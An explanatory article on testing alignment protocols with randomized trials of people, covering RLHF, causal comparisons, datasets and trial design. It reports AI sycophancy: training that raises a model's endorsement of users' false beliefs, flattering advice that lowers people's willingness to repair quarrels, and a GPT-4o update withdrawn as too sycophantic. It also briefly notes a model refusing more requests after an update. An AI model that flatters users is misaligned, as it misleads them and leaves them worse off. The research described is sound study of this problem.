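# Testing AI alignment protocols with controlled studies of human-AI interaction

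## What does it mean to validate an alignment protocol?

An alignment protocol is a procedure for training, instructing or overseeing an AI model so that it acts as people intend. Validating a protocol means showing that the people who use the model are better off with it than they would be without it. Developers more often show a narrower result, such as the model's answers scoring higher on a test. Most of the difficulty is in showing that such a result means users are better off.

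Researchers disagree about what AI should be aligned with. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem et al., 2024), a review of over 400 papers, starts from the idea that an AI should produce the outcomes its creator or user intends, without undesirable side effects. It then lists the targets that different authors have in mind: what a person instructs, what they intend, what their behaviour reveals they prefer, what they would want if rational and informed, what is in their interest, and what is morally right. These targets can easily conflict. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister may prefer to hear yes but be better off hearing no. Researchers therefore need to decide which target they mean before they can measure whether people are better served.

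### Training, instruction, oversight

The best-known training protocol is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer fits a second model, called a preference model or reward model, to their choices. This model gives higher scores to the kinds of answers that people tend to pick. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly. A newer variant replaces some of the human comparisons with grades from a copy of the assistant, which judges answers against a constitution, a document that describes how the assistant should behave.

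An instruction protocol changes the text given to a trained model without changing the model itself. Developers usually do this with a system prompt, which is text placed before every conversation. For example, the prompt might tell the assistant to point out, before taking sides in a quarrel, that it has heard only one account.

Oversight protocols aim to help the people who supervise AI systems. For example, a second model might list the claims in an answer that a reader ought to check. Shen and colleagues describe research on "scalable oversight" as looking for ways to reduce the time and effort of supervision, and to assist supervisors, as AI systems take on work that people struggle to evaluate.

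RLHF deserves a closer look because it can produce the fault that a later protocol has to repair. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the mathematics. In the standard (Bradley–Terry) preference model, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

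where $r$ is the score. Equal scores mean a coin toss; a lead of one point means the rater picks $y$ about 73% of the time. Training then maximizes the expected score, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ and rescales, with $\beta$ standing for how hard the developer optimizes.

Suppose raters like agreement slightly too much, so that every answer endorsing a user's mistaken belief scores one point higher than every answer correcting it. If the original model endorsed the mistake half the time, training raises that to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 2$. If it endorsed the mistake only 2% of the time, training at $\beta = 1$ raises that to about 5%. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that endorsement rises exactly when endorsing the mistake correlates positively with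 $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's answers. For light optimization, this condition reduces to endorsing answers scoring higher on average than correcting ones. Such gaps were common in their experiments, and the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user beyond what the facts support. Shapira and colleagues restrict the term to false beliefs, a definition that suits arithmetic questions better than questions about family conflicts. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) widens it to include "social sycophancy", which is affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", the model contradicts the user's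 statement but still flatters the user.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a protocol for reducing sycophancy in personal advice. In about 38,000 (6%) of some 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A language model used as an automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then built synthetic relationship scenarios based on the ways people push back against Claude. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

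That finding is about the model's replies. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It also does not attribute the drop to the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

### The missing half of every comparison

Take one person who asks the assistant about a quarrel. Let $Y(1)$ be how that person fares if the assistant runs with the protocol, and $Y(0)$ how the same person fares if it runs without. $Y$ could be their willingness to apologize, on a scale from 1 to 7. The protocol's effect on this person is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, and nobody will ever observe it: the person has the conversation under one condition, and the other outcome never happens. A study can aim only at the average over a population,

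$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)].$$

We also need to define "without." The comparison could be the same model minus the extra training, last year's model, or no AI advice at all, and each gives a different value of $Y(0)$ and therefore a different effect.

Comparing people who happened to get the protocol with people who did not will generally miss this average. Write $T = 1$ for the first group and $T = 0$ for the second. The difference between their mean outcomes is

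$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T=1] \;+\; \big(E[Y(0) \mid T=1] - E[Y(0) \mid T=0]\big).$$

The first term is the protocol's effect on the people who got it. The term in brackets is the gap that would have existed between the groups without it. For example, a company might offer its anti-sycophancy protocol as an optional "candid mode", and the people who switch it on might already be more willing to apologize, scoring 5 points against 4 for everyone else. If the protocol adds half a point, the comparison would show a difference of 1.5 points, three times the true effect. Collecting more conversations would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

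Random assignment removes the bracketed term. If a coin flip decides who gets the protocol, $T$ is related to the potential outcomes only by chance, and chance differences matter less as the groups grow. The protocol arm is then a random sample of the participants, so the difference in means estimates $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$. Researchers don't have to know or measure the traits that would otherwise bias the comparison, which is the method's main advantage. Whatever the design, the estimate is only reliable if one person's assignment doesn't affect another's outcome, as it would if two flatmates compared the advice they got, and if people don't leave the two arms for different reasons. If candid advice annoys some participants into quitting, for example, the arms become unbalanced again.

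Cheng and colleagues ran an experiment of this form, in which 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model over eight turns. The sycophantic model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial systems do, which makes it a fair stand-in for a model without the protocol. Sycophancy lowered participants' willingness to repair the relationship by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) from 0.22 to 0.75. The same figure estimates how much removing sycophancy would raise that willingness. Participants also rated the sycophantic responses as higher in quality, so they preferred the responses that left them worse off on this measure.

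### Logs, votes and trial records

Whether anyone can compute such a difference depends on what a dataset records, and the term "human–AI interaction data" covers three different kinds of data.

Interaction logs are stored conversations from ordinary use. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known public set, *WildChat*, by offering free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publish the conversations. Each record holds the text, time stamps, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of their internet address. For *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gathered a million conversations from a website where visitors try out 25 different models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that LMSYS visitors come largely to evaluate models, while WildChat is closer to everyday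 needs.

"Closer" is relative. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared an enlarged WildChat with the histories of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found WildChat heavily skewed towards expert users. It seldom follows anyone over time either: by the count in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), nearly 95% of its users have a single conversation. The more basic gap, for validation, is that neither log contains a $Y$. The record stops when the chat stops, and what became of the quarrel with the sister is anyone's guess. (How accurately anyone can read even the recorded part is a further problem.)

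LMSYS-Chat-1M contains some random assignment. The site's "battle" mode picks two anonymous models at random, but both answer the same visitor side by side, so a later change in that visitor could not be attributed to one model rather than the other.

Collections of preference judgements also record which answers people preferred. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with an assistant and at each turn chose between two candidate responses. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes the Arena Human Preference 140K collection, which pairs user conversations from April to July 2025 with explicit votes. Such data still have the missing-half problem, because the rater sees both answers but not the outcome of either. A vote records only which reply somebody liked on reading it, so votes are well suited to training a preference model but poorly suited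 to testing one. A developer who both trains and tests on votes learns that the training worked, but not whether the votes reflect people's interests.

Unlike logs and votes, experimental records include the condition randomly assigned to each person and an outcome for that person. But they are smaller in scale and come from less natural interactions. Cheng and colleagues' participants were all based in the United States and held one conversation because researchers asked them to. They reported what they intended to do about their conflict, but the data don't show whether they later apologized.

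The counts below for the first three datasets come from Zhao and colleagues and from Zheng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Conversations | People | Verdict on the answers | Chance assigns the condition | Outcome for the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (2024 release) | 1,039,785 | 204,736 internet addresses | No | No | No |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 210,479 internet addresses | No | Only the pair of models, in battle mode | No |
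| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 338,704 | 143 | Yes | No | No |
| Live-chat experiment on sycophancy | 800 | 800 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as stated intentions |

### Four levels of evidence

A trial's result applies to the particular system its participants used. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses how far such a result extends to other systems. The position paper's main proposal is that every claim about alignment should be labeled with the level at which its evidence was gathered.

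Model-level evidence concerns what training has put into the model, such as the objective it was optimized for. Response-level evidence concerns single outputs under fixed inputs, such as how often a model takes the writer's side in a fixed set of posts about quarrels. Interaction-level evidence concerns how the model behaves over several turns with someone who pushes back or leaves out important facts. Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole working system, including its users, rules and supervisors. Anthropic's halved sycophancy rate falls somewhere between the response and interaction levels, because the grader judged one new reply at the end of a longer real conversation.

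The argument for keeping these apart runs as follows. Let deployed behaviour be

$$B = f(M, S, C),$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ the scaffolding around it (system prompt, memory, search, interface, tools) and $C$ the context (who uses it, for what, under what oversight). Consider two clinical systems built on an identical model. Deployment A passes the user's question to the model and returns its first response. Deployment B obliges the model to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Asked about a drug interaction, A answers the question as put, while B declines to commit until it has the missing facts. Any measurement of $M$ alone must return the same verdict on both systems, because $M$ is the same in both. Their behaviour differs. So no such measurement can determine $B$, unless $S$ and $C$ are fixed or make no difference.

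The argument is valid, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. If two systems built on the same model behave differently, the model doesn't fully determine behaviour, but how much it determines remains open. If the better model did better under every system prompt, a developer could compare models in the laboratory and trust the ranking in deployment, even without knowing exactly how each would behave. Whether rankings hold when the scaffolding changes is an empirical question, and the paper offers two pieces of evidence, one more relevant than the other.

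The first is an audit of 16 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Two outside coders read the documentation and scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight properties of interaction. All 16 scored 0 on verification support, which means helping the user check an answer. Only τ-bench scored above 0 on user control over how the model reaches its answer, and it scored 1. A benchmark can use real conversations without being a test of interaction. WildBench's makers drew its tasks from over a million real conversations, but they grade one final response against a checklist, and the benchmark scored 0 on six of the eight properties.

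The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck, was 0.87). This shows that two people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that it measures the right things. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a scheme from another research tradition would have produced a different audit. The finding that every benchmark scored 0 on verification also depended partly on a judgement call. One coder gave the benchmark HELM a 1 for its explanation metrics, and the paper's conservative rule for disagreements changed that to a 0. The audit supports the modest conclusion that current benchmarks barely measure whether people can check what a model tells them, but it provides no evidence on whether rankings hold up.

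In the second piece of evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues ran three models under four system prompts on 15 medical, legal and technical questions, producing 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain. The other three told the model, respectively, to ask for missing facts, to propose a plan and wait for approval, and to state its confidence, assumptions and ways to check the answer. As a control, three of the questions already contained all the needed detail. Coders scored the transcripts without knowing which prompt had produced them.

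On the 12 under-specified questions, the checking prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.33 under all four prompts. Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 1.25 under the plain prompt and 0.50 under the checking prompt, though the variation across its four prompts fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.063$). Llama scored higher than Claude under the plain prompt but much lower under the checking prompt. If these results hold up, a laboratory ranking on this property would mislead anyone who deployed the models with a different prompt, and an instruction protocol that worked on one model might have no effect on another.

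This finding may not hold up in detail. Each average rests on 12 transcripts, and the coders rescored all 180 after meeting to tighten their definitions. GPT-4o's lack of change is also odd, because the paper prints a sample conversation in which GPT-4o, under the checking prompt, lists its confidence, its assumptions and ways to verify the answer. The paper marks this conversation as illustrative and outside the blinded test, so the null result could be partly due to the wording or questions used in the test. The paper's rule of thumb is that evidence at one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. If this refers to scores, it fits poorly with the paper's own numbers, since Claude's 0.42 under the plain prompt did not limit its score under another.

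The larger limit is that no users took part. The questions came from a script, and the coders judged whether a transcript offered help with checking, not whether anyone checked better as a result. In terms of the causal question, the test varied $S$ and observed the text, but did not measure $Y$ for any person. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their work a stress test, and outline a study that would go further. Participants would work through tasks under all four prompts in random order, and the study would measure, among other things, whether their confidence in an answer tracks its correctness. They had not run this study when the paper appeared.

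## Which experiments can show that a protocol caused an improvement?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its anti-sycophancy training leaves people more willing to repair a quarrel. It could randomly assign half the people who ask about quarrels to its new release and half to the old one. The two groups of people would be similar, but the new release may also have more recent knowledge, a different tone and longer answers. The trial would give a fair estimate of the effect of switching releases on people, which is all some customers need, but it couldn't show that the anti-sycophancy training caused the difference. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 has this problem, and assigning users at random would not have solved it.

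The developer therefore has to copy one saved state of a model, then train one copy with the protocol and the other without, keeping everything else the same. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Both copies received the same amount of reinforcement learning, but for one of them the researchers replaced 5% of the usual data with synthetic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. That copy did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found a significant improvement on 30 and a significant decline on 3.

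Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a copy whose 5% came only from health conversations. It improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, so overlap between training topics and test topics can't explain the whole gain. A sycophancy trial could do the same by training a model on conversations about romantic relationships and then recruiting people who have fallen out with a colleague. The study tested its models on benchmarks, not on people, but a trial could use the same pair of models as its two arms.

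### Choosing the comparison

A twin trained without the protocol is only one possible comparator. Suppose people's average willingness to apologize, on a seven-point scale, came out like this:

| Who people talked to | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| The old release | 4.2 |
| A copy with equal extra training on neutral advice conversations | 4.3 |
| The old release with a system prompt asking for candour | 4.5 |
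| The model trained with the protocol | 4.6 |
| No AI | 4.6 |

The protocol's effect is 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 or zero points depending on the comparator, and all four figures are correct. The developer can use the comparison with the old release to decide whether to ship the new model. The neutral-training arm separates the effect of the protocol's content from the effect of more training. A system prompt takes almost no effort to write, so that arm shows whether training improves on a prompt enough to justify the extra work. The no-AI arm shows whether people would have done as well thinking it over alone.

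In the experiment closest to this trial, Cheng and colleagues used system prompts for both arms, with 800 participants. One prompt instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second prompt makes the model side against the user, which is a different fault from flattery and not what an alignment protocol would aim for. The 0.49-point gap between the arms therefore combines the harm of flattery with any effect of blame, and may overstate what a developer would gain by removing flattery alone.

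A neutral arm helps show whether a protocol caused an improvement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,400 US adults talked to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) makes a narrower comparison. Its baseline chatbot had a prompt that imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT, and its more sycophantic chatbot had the same prompt plus encouragement to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". This isolates the effect of a little extra flattery. A protocol would reduce flattery instead, and the benefit of removing it may be smaller than the harm of adding it.

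### People, conversations or responses

Chance can assign people, conversations or single responses to a model, and the choice limits which effects a trial can detect.

If researchers randomly assign each person one model for the whole study, they can look for effects that take time, such as whether someone apologized or stopped asking friends for advice. If they randomly assign a model for each conversation, the same person will use both models. This works for effects that end with the conversation, such as how sure people feel afterwards that they were right, but an apology a month later couldn't be attributed to either model. Randomly assigning a model for each response can show how people react to a single reply, such as whether they push back or reveal more of the story. But by the fifth turn, the user has read replies from both models, so the outcome of the conversation reflects both.

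Sometimes even a person is too small a unit to randomize. If both members of a couple consult the assistant about the same quarrel, the advice one receives can affect the other. Assigning each household to a single arm keeps that influence from crossing between arms.

Most trials that assign people use parallel groups, where each person stays in one arm. In a crossover trial, each person goes through both arms in random order and serves as their own comparison. Say each participant discusses two quarrels, one with each model. Let $\tau$ be the protocol's effect, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be whatever the first and second sessions add for everyone, such as practice or boredom. Let $\lambda$ be the carry-over: how much a candid first conversation still affects a person's answers about the second quarrel. Assume that the old model leaves no such trace. The expected score in session one minus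 the score in session two is then

$$D_{\text{protocol first}} = \tau + (\pi_1 - \pi_2) - \lambda, \qquad D_{\text{protocol second}} = -\tau + (\pi_1 - \pi_2).$$

Crossovers can be so precise because a person's general readiness to apologize cancels out of both differences. Half the gap between the two differences is $\tau - \lambda/2$, where $\tau$ is the protocol's true effect and $\lambda$ is the carry-over. If the protocol adds 0.5 points and the carry-over is 0.4, the trial's estimate will be 0.3 points.

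A longer break between sessions gives a lingering mood time to fade, but it doesn't remove what participants have learned. Someone who has learned to ask how a quarrel looked to their sister will still know to do so a week later. Crossover designs are better suited to self-contained tasks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, each participant did ten tasks in random order: three with no AI, three with the baseline chatbot, three with the more sycophantic one, and one with a condition chosen at random from these three.

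The same study assigned the underlying model, GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, independently of the prompt. A design that varies two things independently is called factorial, and it lets researchers see whether one treatment changes the effect of the other. In the invented example above, training raised willingness from 4.2 to 4.6 under the plain prompt. If people who got both the training and the candid prompt also scored 4.6, the training would add only 0.1 to the 4.5 reached with the candid prompt alone, and a developer might reasonably skip it. Detecting an interaction like this requires many more participants than detecting either effect alone.

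Asking people to choose between two replies side by side is quick and cheap, but it has the same weakness as any preference vote. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants would probably have chosen the flattering model.

A live A/B test is a parallel-group trial on the users of a real product. Any quarrels these users bring are their own, so the test is much less artificial than a study with paid participants. The weak point is usually the outcome measure, because products record ratings and return visits, and flattery can raise both. OpenAI's A/B tests of a GPT-4o update in 2025 looked favourable, but the company soon had to withdraw the update because it was too sycophantic. A follow-up survey of both groups would help.

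A/B tests also need not cost much. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running trials with language models. One pointed out that companies often release products in stages anyway, so planning those stages with academics could produce experimental evidence at little extra cost.

### Running the trial

Paskov and colleagues held their interviews in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomized, with a median of 110 participants. Six of the studies dealt with biology or biological risk, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Most of the interviewees' experience therefore comes from comparing people who have AI with people who don't, rather than comparing two versions of an AI.

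Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, cite these interviews as evidence of what goes wrong and offer 33 guidelines meant to prevent it. They group the guidelines under five principles:

- Construct validity: do the measures capture what they claim to capture?
- Internal validity: did the treatment cause the difference?
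- External validity: which people, tasks and settings does the result extend to?
- Statistical conclusion validity: are the data strong enough for the claim?
- Transparency, repeatability and verification: can outsiders inspect the work and repeat it?

These are the guidelines that matter most for running a sycophancy trial:

| No. | What Kelly and colleagues ask for | In the sycophancy trial |
|---|---|---|
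| 4 | Register the plan in advance and report departures from it | Publish the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis before recruiting |
| 13 | Track compliance, and analyse people by assigned arm | Keep those who consult another chatbot |
| 14 | Give every arm the same interface | Match the chat window and the speed of replies |
| 15 | Check that the treatment took hold | Grade transcripts from both arms for sycophancy |
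| 16 | Use blinding, and report who knew the assignments | Hide the arm from participants, graders and analysts |
| 25 | Justify the control condition | Explain why the comparator is the old release, a neutral twin or a prompt |
| 26 | Name one primary outcome in advance | Willingness to repair the quarrel, with satisfaction as a secondary outcome |
| 33 | Collect baseline data before assigning people | Ask about willingness to apologize before the chat |

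Kelly and colleagues wrote mainly about access to AI, and they recommend in guideline 25 that conditions be identical "except for AI access". A protocol study would need conditions that are identical except for the protocol, which is harder to verify because training can change a model in ways that nobody listed. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better, but most of the guidelines are well justified without such a test.

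Choosing a single primary outcome reduces the risk of a false positive. A sycophancy trial could measure willingness to apologize, certainty of being right, trust in the assistant and other outcomes. With ten independent outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the primary outcome after seeing the results. Researchers who want several primary outcomes can require stronger evidence for each comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* applies such a correction within each group of related comparisons.

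Checking whether the protocol changed the model's answers matters most when a trial finds no effect. Either the protocol didn't change the answers, or it changed them without affecting people, and researchers can only distinguish these explanations by checking the transcripts. Cheng and colleagues verified that both of their models behaved as instructed.

Blinding is easier in this trial than in most of those the practitioners had run. They considered it often infeasible because people know whether they are talking to an AI. In this trial, participants in both arms talk to an AI, and the researchers don't need to tell them which version they have. The blinding won't be perfect, because people who expect sympathy and get a challenge will notice. Asking participants at the end which version they think they had would show how well the blinding worked.

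The model can also change during the study. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Of the nine challenges they drew from the interviews, they classed only this one as native to language models. If an update reaches both arms at the same time, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. If it reaches only one arm, researchers can't separate the effect of the update from that of the protocol. The practitioners proposed that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of the study. Researchers could also run a model with downloadable weights on their own machines.

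Participants may also use another chatbot outside the study. One practitioner contrasted this with a drug trial, where the control group probably can't get the drug. If a fifth of the people in the candid arm take their quarrel to a more flattering assistant and lose the whole benefit, a true effect of 0.5 points will be measured as 0.4. The practitioners suggested blocking sites, handing out restricted laptops, and holding an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

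They also suggested removing the rule-breakers from the data, which conflicts with guideline 13. People who dislike criticism are probably the most likely to look for comfort elsewhere. Removing them would leave the candid arm with people who take criticism well, and the arms would no longer be comparable. The main analysis should keep everyone, and its estimate of 0.4 is the effect of offering the protocol when participants can also use other chatbots. Kelly and colleagues allow a secondary estimate for people who complied. In the simplest case, where the protocol does nothing for those who went elsewhere, researchers divide the main estimate by the share who complied, and $0.4 / 0.8$ recovers the 0.5. The amnesty helps researchers estimate that share.

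People who quit cause a similar problem, and researchers can't keep them in the analysis if they never answer the final questions. In the 1,400-person study, 84.3% of participants in the AI arms completed all 12 sessions over three weeks, while 90% of those in the no-AI arm completed the surveys before and after. The study reported no significant difference in dropout ($\chi^2 = 2.05$, $p = 0.36$), but those numbers fit a comparison of three groups, presumably the three AI arms. That is reassuring for comparisons between versions of the AI, but less so for comparisons with no AI, since sitting through twelve conversations takes more patience than answering two surveys.

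### CollabLLM: a training method tested on people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, ran a user study close to the design above. Their protocol targets a different fault from sycophancy: assistants tend to answer a vague request at once when they ought to ask what the user wants. Wu and colleagues blame training that scores one reply at a time, because a clarifying question is worth little until the user has answered it. They score each reply $m_j$ by how the whole conversation is likely to turn out:

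$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = E\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\ m_j,\ \text{future turns})\big].$$

A language model simulates the user for the next few turns to estimate this average. The score $R^*$ adds task success to an AI judge's rating of the interaction and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and write too much. Training then pushes the model that writes the replies, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, towards higher scores.

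For the user study, Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These were real people in live conversations, but not users of an existing product. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with an unnamed assistant over at least eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the base model, the base model prompted to be proactive and ask clarifying questions, or the trained model. Participants rated the interaction from 1 to 10 every three turns, and at the end they rated both the document and the interaction.

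The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Participants gave its documents an average of 8.50, and 56.9% rated them "very good", against 39.3% with the base model. 63.8% found it highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the base model. It reduced the time people spent by 10.4% relative to the base model and by 15.6% relative to the prompted one. These savings imply that adding the proactive prompt to the base model made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". The results suggest that whether asking questions saves time depends on when the model asks them, which a comparison of only the trained and base models could not have shown.

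The study lacks an arm with equal training on neutral data. Only the trained model had extra training on conversations about writing documents, so some of the gain could come from exposure to the task. In a comparison using simulated users, Wu and colleagues' forward-looking score did better than three scores for immediate replies on task performance, efficiency and interactivity. For real people, the evidence shows that the trained model did better than the base model, but it is weaker support for the claim that the forward-looking score caused the improvement.

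The participants also graded their own documents. This is defensible for a writing assistant, which is largely meant to please the writer, but it would be a poor way to test a protocol meant to reduce flattery, because people may give higher grades when they are flattered. People don't always like being agreed with, though. One participant who had worked with the base model complained that "the AI just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

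### Reusing the data of finished experiments

Trials with people are expensive, so it makes sense to reuse data from earlier ones. For *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people for a card game and released the data. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile would be red, and stated their confidence. An AI then gave its probability that the card would be red, and the participant could revise the guess.

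The study defines "alignment" narrowly. Alignment is perfect if, whenever the person and the AI are both at least as confident of red in one case as in another, red is at least as likely in the first case. The study measures misalignment as the largest drop in the probability of red that breaks this rule.

Of the 703 participants, 302 provided data for adjusting the AI and 401 formed four groups. Three groups had the same AI but saw different selections of cards, which the researchers tilted towards the AI's estimate, away from it, or not at all. Tilting towards the AI's estimate produced the most misalignment (0.20, against 0.06 with no tilt), because the cards concealed or even reversed the information that the AI lacked. The fourth group also saw cards tilted towards the AI's estimate, but the researchers had used the data from the 302 participants to adjust its AI's confidence values.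 This reduced misalignment to 0.12.

Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. The adjusted AI improved final guesses by only 2 points. The evidence for that gain was strong when people started with the best guess and weak when they did not.

The 2-point gap is more useful for validating a protocol than the 15-point gap, because only the fourth group got a different AI. The 15-point gap came from showing people different cards, which changed what they knew as well as how closely it matched the AI's information. That gap also compares only people whose first guess was wrong. The cards affected who guessed wrong, so random assignment no longer makes these people comparable. The test of the adjusted AI has less of this problem, because both groups saw similarly tilted cards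 and made their first guess in each round before seeing the AI's number.

*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2021) reports an older experiment in which over 1,100 crowdworkers did tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. They received advice labeled as coming from either an AI or people. Under both labels, the advice was the same average of about 50 earlier participants' answers. On paintings, accuracy rose by 11.8 points with the AI label and 7.1 with the human label. On sarcasm, it rose by 3.3 points with either label. Because the label was assigned at random, the experiment can show the label's effect.

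In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) used both datasets to study whether alignment makes it easier to learn when to trust an AI. Suppose a person has $|H|$ levels of confidence, the AI has $|B|$, and there are $T$ decisions. In general, a learner must find the right decision for every combination of levels, and in the worst case the total loss while learning grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T}$. Under perfect alignment, the learner needs to find only one cut-off in the AI's confidence for each level of their own. The total loss then grows no faster than $\sqrt{|H|\,T \log T}$, however many levels the AI has.

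They then ran learning algorithms 100 times over reshuffled records from the card game and from 471 participants in the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Algorithms that assumed alignment had smaller losses while learning than one that didn't, except on an income-guessing task.

The theorems don't depend on these data, but the reanalysis can't show that alignment helps people learn, because only algorithms learned in it. Reshuffling erased the order in which participants saw the cases, and the algorithms got the right answer after every decision, whereas Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants no feedback on individual questions. Alignment in their data also varied by task, so a difference in alignment is also a difference between tasks, such as those about paintings and incomes, and randomly assigning the label doesn't separate the two.

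Data from a sycophancy trial would have the same limits. Another researcher could regrade the transcripts for some new quality and compare the arms, because participants were assigned at random. They could also check whether the effect was larger among younger people, and use the result as a hypothesis for a further trial. But they couldn't learn what a newer protocol would have done for these participants, or whether participants apologized if nobody had asked them about it.

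### Consent and harm

If a protocol works, people in the comparison arm got worse advice, as those in the sycophantic arm did in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. The sycophantic arm arguably did little extra harm, since commercial models endorsed users about as often and participants might have heard the same at home. The non-sycophantic arm carried a different risk, because a model instructed to treat the user's actions as unacceptable might say so to someone who had rightly left a violent partner. Researchers can avoid both problems by using a model that people already have as the comparator and testing a protocol that tells the model to follow the facts.

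Researchers who need a deliberately worse model can reduce the risk to participants by limiting what they discuss with it. In the user studies for *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), sycophantic assistants would discuss only a set of harmless topics, and the interface refused all others. An ethics board approved the studies beforehand, and participants gave informed consent and could withdraw at any time. The topic restriction protects people well, but it also excludes the conversations that a trial of personal advice needs to study. Such a trial could instead allow real but minor quarrels and screen out anything involving violence or a crisis.

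Informed consent can make blinding harder. Kelly and colleagues want participants to know that an AI is involved and that researchers are recording the conversation, and to opt in actively rather than through a pre-ticked box. They also ask for ethics board approval and an explanation afterwards if researchers deceive people. Researchers can tell participants that the assistants differ in how readily they agree, without revealing who has which. The explanation afterwards matters most for people in the flattering arm, who may otherwise leave too confident that they were right. Kelly and colleagues also suggest offering the control group access to the AI after the study. The equivalent here would be a second conversation with the candid model.

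Publishing the conversations requires separate consent. The workers in the study by Wu and colleagues agreed to public release. They were told to leave out personal details and could write a personal statement for a fictional character. This approach doesn't work for conversations about quarrels, because the other person in the quarrel hasn't consented and may be easy to recognize.

Kelly and colleagues also ask researchers to list possible harms in advance, check for them with the same questions in every arm, and set thresholds for pausing or stopping the study. They count unequal dropout between arms as a possible sign of harm. In a sycophancy trial, the listed harms might include distress after a candid answer and a hasty break-up after a flattering one. These duties are hardest to meet in a live A/B test, because users have typically accepted only general terms of service and can't withdraw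 from a trial if they don't know about it.

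## How many people and conversations does a study need?

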